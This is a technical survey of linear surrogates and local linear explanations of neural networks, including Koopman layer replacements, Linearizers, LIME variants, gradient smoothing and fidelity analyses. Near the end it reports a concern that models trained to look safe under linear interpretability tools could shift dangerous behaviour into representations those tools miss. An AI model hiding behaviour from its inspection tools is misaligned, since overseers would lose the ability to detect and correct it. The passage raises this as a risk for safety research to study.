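Most networks apply each layer only once, so a gap in the eigenvalues is a weak reason to discard components. The singular values of the map from dictionary to output are more relevant because they describe a single application. The truncated model's predictions still need to be checked, since directions with little variance can matter a great deal, as Salfati's projections of GPT-2 showed.

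*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) treats a transformer's depth as time and, for each topic, fits one matrix to the layer-to-layer transitions from every prompt and depth. The matrix's eigenvalues describe what would happen if the model applied one average layer repeatedly. The real layers have different weights, and some are much closer to linear than others.

The eigenvalues also depend on the dictionary, unless it spans an invariant subspace. In that case, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) emphasizes, they are the same for any basis of that subspace. In the example, replacing x₁² with x₁² + x₂ changes the matrix but not its eigenvalues, which remain 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5.

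If the dictionary isn't closed, an eigenvalue can be misleading. The fit to x → x² has an eigenvalue of 6/7 for the function x² + 0.6, so it predicts that this function's value shrinks by a seventh at each step. At x = 1, the value doesn't change. *Koopman operator theory* (2026), a tutorial, shows how results depend on the dictionary and points to variants of the method designed to avoid spurious eigenvalues.

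### Replacing the layers of trained classifiers

In *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) replaced all the nonlinear layers of a small digit classifier with one such matrix. The network had five hidden layers of 20 units each. The first hidden layer and the output layer had no activation function, so all the nonlinearity was between the first hidden layer and the fifth. They fitted the matrix on the 58,052 MNIST training images that the network classified correctly, and tested it on 10,000 other images.

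| Dictionary | Functions | Accuracy | Average error in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and the 20 unit values | 21 | 79.71% | 6.62 |
| The same, plus products of two | 231 | 93.54% | 3.23 |
| Radial basis functions | 231 | 94.69% | 2.38 |
| Products of up to three | 1,771 | 95.67% | 2.00 |
| Radial basis functions | 1,771 | 96.01% | 1.32 |
| Original network | – | 95.62% | – |

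(A radial basis function measures how close a hidden state is to that of one randomly chosen training image. These dictionaries also include the unit values themselves.)

The first row is an ordinary matrix replacement, so adding quadratic terms recovers most of the accuracy it loses. However, a surrogate can be accurate without closely matching the network's behaviour. The last surrogate beats the network by 0.39 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 39 images. Sugishita and colleagues found that some predicted hidden states were quite inaccurate even when the final answer was right, because the answer depends only on which output is largest.

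The surrogate is also larger than the layers it replaces. The four original layers have 1,680 weights and biases. The matrix from 1,771 functions to 20 unit values has 35,420 entries, and the one from 231 functions has 4,620.

Sugishita and colleagues also compressed the matrix, and found that about ten singular values were enough to approximate the hidden layers' behaviour. With fewer than half of the original parameters, the compressed surrogates were more accurate than networks pruned by removing small weights. However, the surrogates were about 80% accurate at a fifth to two fifths of the original size, and the plain matrix in the first row reaches that accuracy with a quarter of the parameters. After the researchers fine-tuned all the compressed models, the pruned networks were at least as accurate as the surrogates.

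A follow-up raises doubts about how much these matrices reveal about the network. Kimura and Ohkubo (2026), in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, repeated the experiment ten times and also tried a version that ignores the first hidden layer and starts from the first 20 principal components of the images, which can be computed without any network. With products of up to three components, this version averaged 95.86% accuracy, compared with 95.89% for the original method. The success of cubic terms may therefore reflect the nature of handwritten digits more than the computation inside this classifier.

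Kimura and Ohkubo wanted models suited to optical hardware, which multiplies matrices efficiently but handles nonlinear functions badly, so they trained the matrix to match the network's class probabilities, with a small weight on the correct labels. This raised accuracy to 96.77%, almost a percentage point above the network's 95.88%. When they used an 18-layer residual network as the teacher, the surrogates were less accurate than it was, and a gap remained on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images.

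In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) replaced one hidden layer at a time in two networks. The first classified points in the plane by which half of a yin-yang symbol they fell in, and the second classified MNIST digits.

| Layer replaced | Yin-yang accuracy | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 97.20% |
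| First | 91.3% | 92.04% |
| Second | 75.8% | 94.81% |
| Third | 97.3% | 95.80% |

To get the extra coordinates, Aswani and colleagues inserted ten new ReLU layers before the layer they wanted to replace and trained them to leave the network's output almost unchanged. They then used ten successive hidden states as the dictionary. For the first layer in the table, this gave 80 coordinates in the yin-yang network and 2,560 in the MNIST network. The final step is linear in these coordinates, but computing them takes ten nonlinear layers, and the matrix replaces only one.

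The extra coordinates helped. With only one state in the dictionary, accuracy after replacing the third MNIST layer was 28.22%. But in that version a single matrix has to describe all the transitions between the inserted layers, so it is a poor baseline. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a least-squares matrix fitted directly to the original layer's inputs and outputs.

Neither method obviously scales to large models. Taking products of up to three values gives 1,771 functions for 20 units, but about 11.5 billion for the 4,096 entries of a hidden state in Mistral 7B.

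### Networks built to be linear in learned coordinates

One can also train a network that has suitable coordinates by design, instead of choosing coordinates for an existing network. Berman and colleagues presented such networks, which they call Linearizers, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A Linearizer has the form f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)), and training adjusts A, g_x and g_y together. The functions g_x and g_y each have six invertible blocks. A typical block splits its input in two and uses one half to compute a shift and a scale for the other. It leaves the first half unchanged, so one can always recompute the shift and scale and undo them.

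Linearity is exact in these coordinates, unlike in those of a fitted Koopman matrix. When g_x and g_y are the same network g, applying f a hundred times gives g⁻¹(A¹⁰⁰g(x)), because each g cancels the g⁻¹ before it. Berman and colleagues used this to generate images by flow matching, which turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. In a Linearizer each step is a matrix multiplication, so they multiplied the matrices together once and then generated each picture in a single step.

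Berman and colleagues tested this on MNIST and on photographs of faces, and measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. Generating images in a hundred steps gave an FID of 127, collapsing those steps into one gave 131, and collapsing a thousand steps into one gave 123. The conference summary describes one-step generation with "no quality loss", which is roughly true relative to their own multi-step model. They acknowledge that the scores are not competitive with the best image generators.

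Other tests were equally small. A Linearizer recognized facial attributes with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a standard 50-layer residual network. In weather forecasting, its squared error was 0.167 at the shortest horizon and 0.368 at the longest, somewhat higher than that of the specialized model PatchTST (0.159 and 0.334). Berman and colleagues also trained Linearizers to imitate three existing image encoders. The copies scored about as well as the originals on standard measures of how cleanly an encoder separates features such as shape and position, but these measures don't test how closely the copies' outputs match the originals'.

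A Linearizer can't represent every function exactly. With a single number as input and output, A is also a number, so f is constant if A is zero and otherwise never gives two inputs the same output. This rules out ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero but keeps positive ones distinct. For inputs with at least two dimensions, Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite dataset to any accuracy, but the proof doesn't cover its behaviour between the data points. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes the design by letting the coordinate maps discard information, so that A acts on a smaller space.

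### What the matrix explains

Adding a network's own output to the list of coordinates always makes the network perfectly linear, as in the ReLU example. The matrix then only copies that coordinate, which explains nothing. An exact fit in new coordinates is therefore informative only if a reader can understand the coordinates independently of the network.

The examples differ widely in how easy their coordinates are to understand. In Brunton and colleagues' map, x₁² is as easy to understand as x₁. Sugishita and colleagues' matrix assigns weights to products of hidden units, which have no known meaning individually. Their radial basis functions compare an image with stored examples, so the surrogate resembles a kernel machine. The coordinates in a Linearizer are the outputs of another deep network.

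For a single Linearizer, even the numbers in A may mean very little. In the earlier example of squaring through logarithms, A is 2, but the same function has A = 1 if g_x is 2 log x instead of log x. Berman and colleagues show that the two coordinate networks can absorb everything in A except its rank, the number of independent directions it keeps.

Using the same coordinates for input and output removes some of this freedom, and A then determines the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues still depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, squaring x multiplies log x by two but (log x)³ by eight.

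We can learn more from the matrices when several functions share the same coordinates. Berman and colleagues trained a Linearizer to repaint photographs in different artistic styles, using a separate matrix for each style but the same g_x and g_y throughout. The styles therefore differ only in their matrices, and averaging two matrices produces a blend of the two styles. We still need to understand g_x and g_y to work out what a particular matrix entry does to a photograph.

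## Theory and experiment: linear explanations near a single input

New coordinates can make a network linear everywhere, but people may not be able to interpret them. The alternative is to keep the original coordinates and use a linear approximation only near a single input. For a smooth network, this approximation is always accurate in a small enough neighbourhood, and the network's curvature determines how small the neighbourhood must be.

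### The error of the tangent

The natural surrogate near an input x is the tangent, which predicts f(x) + ∇f(x)·v for the input x + v. Suppose the input Hessian has a spectral norm of at most L everywhere within distance r of x. On the straight line from x to x + v, the slope of f then changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a distance s the tangent's slope is off by at most Ls, and adding up these errors from 0 to r gives

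|f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v| ≤ ½Lr².

Take a single tanh unit, f(x) = tanh(w·x), with a weight vector w of length 2. The second derivative of tanh is never larger than 0.77, so L is at most 0.77 × 2² = 3.08. The table shows what happens when the input starts at w·x = 0.5 and moves in the direction of w.

| Distance moved | Change in output | Change predicted by tangent | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
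| 0.01 | 0.0156 | 0.0157 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.786 | 0.343 | 0.385 |

Shortening the step from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the error about a hundred times smaller. The error falls from 11% to 1% of the change in output.

The bound covers the worst direction, and the tangent's error is much smaller in most others. If the unit has 100 inputs, a random step of length 0.5 changes w·x by about 0.1, and the tangent is off by about 0.004 instead of 0.343.

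### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is affine within each region where the same units stay on, so its Hessian is zero and the tangent approximation is exact there. The slope changes abruptly at the region's boundary, and the bound no longer applies.

For a single ReLU unit with input 0.01, the tangent is exact until the input falls by more than 0.01. Beyond that, the error is the distance moved minus 0.01, so a step of 0.1 gives an error of 0.09. The error grows linearly with the distance, not quadratically. Shrinking the neighbourhood from 1 to 0.1 therefore hardly reduces the error relative to the distance moved, but below 0.01 the error is zero.

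These regions can be very small. The distance from an input x to the boundary of a first-layer unit is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. In a random layer of 1,000 units without biases, and with standard normal inputs, the nearest boundary is on average about 0.00125 away. Two random inputs with 784 features are about 40 apart. (Trained networks may have larger or smaller regions.)

The tangent at x is exact within the region containing x, and it can remain a useful approximation outside it. Crossing one boundary switches a single unit on or off, which may barely change the gradient. If every gradient within distance r of x differs from ∇f(x) by at most D in norm, the tangent's error within that distance is at most Dr, however many boundaries are crossed.

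### How LIME fits its surrogate

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, doesn't use derivatives, so it works for any model that one can query. For an image, it has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments, and describe any altered version by a list of ones and zeros for the segments that are present or absent.
2. Generate altered versions, called neighbours, by replacing random segments with a plain colour, and run the model on each.
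3. Give each neighbour a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the bandwidth.
4. Fit a linear function of the ones and zeros to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, with at most k nonzero coefficients. The default for k is six.

The coefficients estimate the effect of removing whole segments, which can differ greatly from the effect of a slight change in the pixels.

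A smaller σ makes the explanation more local, but *s-LIME* shows that it can also make the surrogate break down. If removing one segment gives a distance of 1, then at σ = 0.1 the closest neighbours have a weight of e^(−100), or about 10^(−43), while the original image has a weight of 1. The surrogate is then effectively fitted to one data point, which a constant matches perfectly. In exact arithmetic the tiny weights would still determine a slope, but rounding errors or a small penalty on the coefficients can easily outweigh their effect.

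This can also happen with continuous features, because LIME generates neighbours independently of σ and few of them land close to the input. In one example, which used a random forest to classify wines, every coefficient was zero at σ = 0.1. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed which features ranked as most important. For the two wines whose scores the paper plots, the surrogate never explained more than about 60% of the variance, and R² did not always rise with σ.

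*s-LIME* addresses this by drawing the neighbours from a distribution of width σ and weighting them all equally. For tabular data, this distribution is a Gaussian centred on the input. For images, the method fades each segment part of the way to black instead of removing it. If the model is differentiable and the fit has no limit on the number of coefficients, the coefficients approach the gradient as σ goes to zero. With Gaussian neighbours and unlimited samples, they equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood for any σ.

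The method still needs a sensible σ. A random forest is piecewise constant, so a very local fit gives a slope of zero, which is correct but doesn't explain the forest's decision. The method also can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent, with nothing in between.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* measured the effect of sampling on a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives the root mean squared error between the surrogate's outputs and the network's probabilities on a wine dataset with 13 features. LEMON also fits a linear surrogate but samples within the neighbourhood. The last column gives the error for a piecewise linear surrogate that uses the same sampling as LEMON.

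| Bandwidth σ | LIME | LEMON | Piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

The paper gives LIME's default bandwidth as ¾√n for n features, which is 2.7 here, but *s-LIME* gives it as 0.75. At σ = 4, LIME does worse than a surrogate that always outputs 0.5. That surrogate's error can't exceed 0.5 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

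At σ = 0.1 the piecewise linear surrogate has no advantage over LEMON, so little of the remaining error on this scale comes from the surrogate being linear. Errors fall as the neighbourhood shrinks, but the network's output also varies less there, so R² doesn't necessarily rise. Across all five datasets and three types of model, errors were on average 47% lower with LEMON than with LIME, and 65% lower with the piecewise linear surrogate than with LIME, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement.

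### Infidelity and curvature

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, grade an explanation by how well it predicts changes in the output. An explanation Φ gives each feature a score, and a random perturbation I is subtracted from the input. The infidelity is

E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The explanation with the lowest infidelity comes from a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations, with no constant term.

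The Taylor bound limits the infidelity of the gradient. If no perturbation is longer than r, the quantity being squared is at most ½Lr², so the infidelity is at most L²r⁴/4. For the tanh unit with r = 0.1, this bound is 0.00024. The best explanation for the same perturbations has an infidelity no higher than the gradient's.

The perturbations also determine the kind of explanation. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient. Replacing random subsets of features with a baseline, with suitable probabilities, gives the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still contain most of the same information.

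An infidelity of zero may mean very little if the perturbations lack variety. For example, if the only perturbation of the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) moves both features to 0, the output falls by 1. Any two scores that add up to 1 then have an infidelity of zero, including 100 and −99.

Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most r. For a gradient, sensitivity is at most Lr, so low curvature helps with both measures. A constant explanation has zero sensitivity but gives the user no information, so they don't recommend minimizing sensitivity alone. They find that a moderate amount of averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity.

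### Grainy gradients and the cost of smoothing

The gradient of an image classifier has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. For ReLU networks, this image tends to look like noise. SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, regard this smoothing as a loss of faithfulness. Their framework is "spectral" in a different sense from the rest of the theory: it concerns frequencies, not eigenvalues. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad patches and fast ones for fine grain. If S(ω) is the share of an explanation's power at frequency ω, its expected frequency is

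EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

and a grainier explanation has a higher EF.

They treat a smoothed explanation as the exact gradient of some other function f̃. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the gradients of f and f̃, summed over the data. Because f̃ is usually unknown, they use the change in EF as a proxy for the gap. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by either measure.

They trace the grain to the kinks in ReLU. In place of ReLU they trained networks with softplus,

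(1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βx)),

which approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so the Taylor bound applies again. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette (a small subset of the ImageNet photographs), EF rose on average with β over ten training runs per dataset. The table compares convolutional networks on Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images, with all values multiplied by 10,000.

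| Explanation | ReLU: EF | ReLU: change in EF | Softplus, β = 0.9: EF | Softplus: change in EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Replacing ReLU with softplus roughly halved the EF of the raw gradient, leaving little for SmoothGrad to remove. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair. But the softplus network is a different network, so its cleaner gradients don't explain the ReLU network's predictions.

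The effect of SmoothGrad also depends on the architecture. On a pretrained vision transformer, it changed EF by only 0.001, compared with 0.017 on ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The transformer uses GELU, a smooth activation function, but a comparison of transformers with ReLU and GELU suggested that the architecture contributed more to this difference than the activation function did.

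The change in EF is a weak test of faithfulness. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that EF is unaffected by shifts and rotations, but this means an explanation could highlight the wrong side of the picture without changing EF. They also convert pixel values to ranks before computing EF, which discards the sizes of those values. Their theorem linking grain in the gradient to sharp transitions in the network relies partly on kernel methods, and they advise caution where kernel theory is known to give misleading results, as it can about depth.

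Their view of smoothing seems to contradict that of Yeh and colleagues because the two groups measure different things. In the earlier example of a line with a tiny ripple, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 gives almost exactly 1. The mean squared difference between this average and the true gradient is 50, a large explanation gap. Yet the smoothed slope predicts the effect of a step of 0.1 to within 0.02, while the prediction from the true gradient at x = 0 is off by about 1. Smoothing can therefore help predict the effect of a realistic change even though it makes the derivative less accurate.

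### When a gradient tells us anything about the model

A gradient can be correct at one input and still give no information about the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines when an explanation is informative. Suppose a user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output at x. The explanation rules out every function in the class that has the same output at x but would have received a different explanation. It is informative if ruling these functions out strictly lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set that remains, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels of 1 and −1 on random inputs.

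For affine functions, the gradient is as informative as possible because the gradient and the output at x together determine the function. Only one candidate therefore remains, and a single function can't adapt to random labels.

Now suppose the user knows only that the model is differentiable and stays within some small distance ε of an affine function. The line with the ripple is an example. Any function in this class can be bent in a tiny neighbourhood of x to give it any gradient there, without changing its values at the other inputs, where the labels are. The functions with the observed gradient therefore fit random labels as well as the whole class does, so the gradient is uninformative, even though every function in the class is nearly affine. The same argument works for the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues report similar results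 for piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

Limiting the length of the gradient doesn't help, because the gradient could still change abruptly near x. The gradient at x becomes informative if its rate of change is also limited, which for smooth functions is the bound L on the Hessian. Alternatively, the provider of the explanation can certify that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within distance r of x. By the Taylor bound, the tangent is then accurate to within ½δr² in that neighbourhood.

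The problem also affects methods that use more than a tiny neighbourhood of the input. SHAP values depend on the model's outputs over much of the input space, and Günther and colleagues prove that these values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations in their current form would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

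The paper's theorems don't fully support its title. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knows. Training doesn't produce arbitrary differentiable functions, so a user who knew more about trained networks might learn something from a gradient. An explanation also counts as informative if it reduces complexity even slightly, so an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful.

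### Guarantees from sampling

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give a guarantee that requires enough queries to the model but no knowledge of its curvature. The inputs are d yes-or-no features coded as 1 and −1, and the model's output lies between −1 and 1. An explanation is a weight vector w with at most k nonzero entries for which w·x equals the model's output f(x) at the input x being explained.

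In one example, a bank's model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%. The explanation has two terms. A low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points, and a short credit history adds 11.

They would like other customers with the same score w·z to get nearly the same rate. The relevance error measures how far f falls short of this, as the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over random inputs z near x with w·z = w·x. For a classifier with outputs 1 and −1, it is the probability that such an input gets a different label from x.

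Minimizing this error exactly is intractable for large networks. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks, which means it is at least as hard as a search in which checking each candidate requires counting over exponentially many cases. Even checking whether a given explanation meets a chosen error threshold is PP-hard.

They therefore minimize the fidelity error, the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all the random inputs near x, which is easy to estimate by sampling. Each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so here a larger σ makes the neighbourhood narrower. The guarantee is

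relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The factor arises because a random neighbour leaves all k features in the explanation unchanged with probability (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), and every such neighbour has the same score as x. Neighbours with that score therefore make up at least this share of the total, so their average error is at most the overall average times the inverse of this share. For five features, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, so an explanation with a large fidelity error may still have a small relevance error.

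Koriche and colleagues offer two algorithms for the sampled problem. The first, mixed-integer programming, finds the best explanation for the sample but can take exponential time. With k = 5 and d = 100, the theory requires about 2.9 million samples to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even if the explanation fits that sample perfectly, the theory guarantees only that its relevance error is below 0.19 when σ = 2. Koriche and colleagues say that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

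The second algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, alternates gradient steps with a projection that keeps only k weights and restores the exact match at x. It runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee multiplies the best achievable fidelity error on the sample by a further factor of 1 + 81k·cosh²(σ/2), which is about 965 for k = 5 and σ = 2. The relevance error can't exceed 1, so with the factor of 1.9 included, the guarantee is informative only if the best fidelity error is below about 0.0005.

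The algorithms did much better in experiments than these worst-case figures suggest. Their relevance errors rarely differed from each other by more than a few hundredths, and both were consistently lower than LIME's. Mixed-integer programming proved its solutions optimal within seconds on small and medium problems but not on the largest ones. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to the fact that it does not have to match the model's output at x, the prediction it is supposed to explain.

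## Tests of explanations: what an accurate linear surrogate leaves out

A linear surrogate can match a network closely and still not serve its purpose. Fidelity measures only how close the match is, but people also use surrogates to find out why a network predicts well or how it arrives at an answer. High fidelity is weak evidence on both questions.

### Fidelity and accuracy on the same data

Eshbaugh compared three models on each dataset: a ReLU network, a baseline (ordinary linear regression fitted to the true answers) and a linear surrogate (linear regression fitted to the network's outputs). In the table, fidelity is the surrogate's R² against the network's outputs. The other columns give each model's R² against the true answers.

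| Dataset | Fidelity | Baseline | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The synthetic target values are x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about zero, so the best line through it is flat, and both linear models fail. On the insurance data, the surrogate explains 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but predicts actual costs worse than the baseline. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over linear regression lies in the part of its function that the surrogate leaves out.

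### Why the surrogate cannot beat the baseline

Much of this follows from algebra that the paper leaves implicit. Let y be the true answer, f the network's output, g the surrogate and b the baseline. Suppose that both linear models are exact least-squares fits on the same distribution that one uses to score them. The baseline's error y − b is then uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, including b − g, so

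E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − b)²] + E[(b − g)²].

Fitting y and f separately and subtracting the results is the same as fitting y − f, the network's own error. So b − g is the linear part of that error, and in words

surrogate's error = baseline's error + linear part of the network's error.

The last term can't be negative, so the surrogate never beats the baseline on that distribution. It matches the baseline if the network's error has no linear trend, for example when the network predicts the true conditional mean (the average answer for each input). Any advantage a network has over the best linear model must therefore come from its nonlinear part.

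For a network that predicts the conditional mean, the variance of its output is its R² times the variance of y. The surrogate is then identical to the baseline, whose output variance is the baseline's R² times the variance of y. Therefore

fidelity = baseline's R² / network's R².

For the insurance data this gives 0.78/0.87, or 0.90, close to the reported 0.92. In this case the surrogate would capture none of the improvement that justified using a network, despite its high fidelity of 0.90.

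The surrogate's own score of 0.67 fits this picture badly. As shares of the variance of y, the errors in the decomposition are

0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11.

The network's total error is only 0.13, so 0.11 of it would be linear and 0.02 nonlinear. Adding the linear function b − g to the network would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and training is unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement. If the network were close to the conditional mean, as the fidelity suggests, the surrogate would score about 0.78.

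The 0.67 may be a misprint, or the surrogate may not have been an exact fit. The identity can also fail in finite samples if the models are fitted on some examples and scored on others. The synthetic results show a small effect of this kind, since they include a negative R², which an exact least-squares fit can't have on its own data. The surrogate doesn't beat the baseline, as expected from the algebra, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

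An earlier version of the paper describes a similar pattern for a dataset on concrete strength. The surrogate missed about 36% of the variance in the network's output. The part it missed seemed to contain nearly all of the network's improvement over the baseline, and would have to contain all of that improvement if the fits were exact.

### Equal fidelity with opposite results

The third dataset covers California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested it on the two ends as well. The full results are on Eshbaugh's conference poster, where RMSE is the root mean squared error against the true prices.

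| Income group | Fidelity | Network's RMSE | Surrogate's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is almost the same in the middle and at the top, but the surrogate is much worse than the network in the middle and better than it at the top. To see how this can happen, write the surrogate's error y − g as (y − f) + (f − g), then square and average:

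E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − f)²] + E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(y − f)(f − g)].

This holds for any surrogate and any distribution. Fidelity fixes the second term as a share of the network's output variance but gives no information about the third, which depends on the true answers. Among the top 10%, the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.152 below the network's, so the third term must be at most −0.152. This means that when the network predicted a higher price than the surrogate, its prediction tended to be too high. The network's nonlinear part made its predictions more accurate in the middle and bottom groups but less accurate in the top group.

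The evidence for the reversal is not very strong. The gap between the two models is 0.086, and Eshbaugh gives a margin of ±0.069 for the network's error in the top group.

### The claim that networks are almost linear

Some people go much further than reporting a fidelity score. In the 2023 forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a writer who posts as Beren argues that networks are almost completely linear inside. Beren calls the idea "pretty speculative" but lists a good deal of circumstantial evidence for it:

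- In some image generators, moving the hidden state in one direction adds sunglasses or long hair to a face.
- Linear probes can find many properties of the input in a network's hidden states, and erasing a linear subspace can often remove a concept.
- One can average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point, or add their LoRA updates together, and the result usually works.

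The first two items concern directions in the hidden states, and the last concerns the weights. None of them measures whether a linear map can reproduce the network's outputs. When readers asked about this, Beren replied that the mapping from input to output is clearly nonlinear. Beren claims that a network encodes its input into a space where adding and scaling vectors combines features sensibly, then decodes the result. This resembles the Linearizers of Berman and colleagues, where the nonlinearity is also in the encoder and decoder.

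Readers gave evidence against even this weaker claim. One pointed to work on erasing concepts with nonlinear kernels, which found that the encodings of concepts have nonlinear components. Erasing a concept with one kernel didn't stop other kernels from recovering it. The same reader noted that the tangent kernels of realistic networks keep changing throughout training, and that none of these kernels reproduces how the networks improve with more data. Beren accepted the point about tangent kernels and guessed that feature representations are perhaps 90% linear, but called the number completely uncalibrated.

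Another reader thought the evidence was irrelevant and proposed testing linearity directly by comparing f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y), and f(kx) with kf(x), on real data. This test would need changes. The function f(x) = x + 1 counts as linear here but fails the test because of the constant, and adding two photographs produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Measuring R² on real inputs avoids both problems.

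The discussion also contains a plausible argument for linear features. A network may represent more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, so their directions overlap a little and interfere. Suppose the interference changes the strength of a concept from t to t + ε. A linear reading is then off by ε, whatever t is, while a quadratic reading is off by 2tε + ε², which depends on t. The commenter who suggested this thought that a proof might exist but didn't know of one.

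Beren also says the thesis could be wrong, since people may find linear structure only because their tools detect nothing else. If developers then trained models to appear safe when examined with those tools, dangerous behaviour might move into nonlinear representations that the tools can't detect.

Even if the 90% were accurate, the task could depend on the remainder. Suppose a network outputs 10a + bc, where a, b and c are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The surrogate 10a has an R² of 100/101, or 0.99. But if the task is to tell whether b and c have the same sign, the surrogate does no better than chance. Real networks behave somewhat like this. When Salfati kept 99.9% of the variance of GPT-2's middle states, perplexity still tripled, and in Balogh's experiment most of the damage from replacing an MLP occurred on a small share of tokens.

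### Linear features and nonlinear computation

A network can compute a feature nonlinearly and still store it in a form that a linear probe can read. For example, a layer might receive two bits, x₁ and x₂, and have two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first unit minus twice the second is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so a linear probe on the hidden units can read this feature perfectly. But if all four combinations of bits are equally common, the best linear surrogate from the bits to this feature is the constant 1/2, with an R² of 0.

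Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture of transformers forces many features into linear form. A transformer passes information through linear maps, such as the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. They call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a linear function of such a map's output recovers its value in all of them. They prove that everything in the hidden state relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

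The proof is short. If a feature is communicable, there is a fixed vector w for which w·h gives the feature's value (or a function of it) in every context, where h is the hidden state. Two states with the same value can therefore differ only in directions at right angles to w. The proof is correct, but the definition already assumes that a linear function can read the feature. The theorem doesn't show that all features used by a transformer are communicable, or describe how earlier layers computed w·h. In the two-bit example, w is (1, −2), and that earlier computation is nonlinear.

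To test the role of the linear output, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual final matrix. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, so most of the information was evidently in a form the probe couldn't use. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. Linear structure can therefore arise even when the output layer doesn't require it.

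The middle layers of an ordinary transformer are less constrained than its output, because each MLP can extract nonlinear features from the hidden state. Saurez and colleagues concede that their theorem may also not hold for features that control attention patterns.

They also report evidence that many features are linear. They took the hidden state for a word such as "France" as a direction and used it to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without training a probe. On LLaMA3-8B, this method identified the right country out of five for 83% of phrases, and the right emotion out of six for 52%. These scores come from the best attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) for each task, so the choice of head probably inflates them somewhat.

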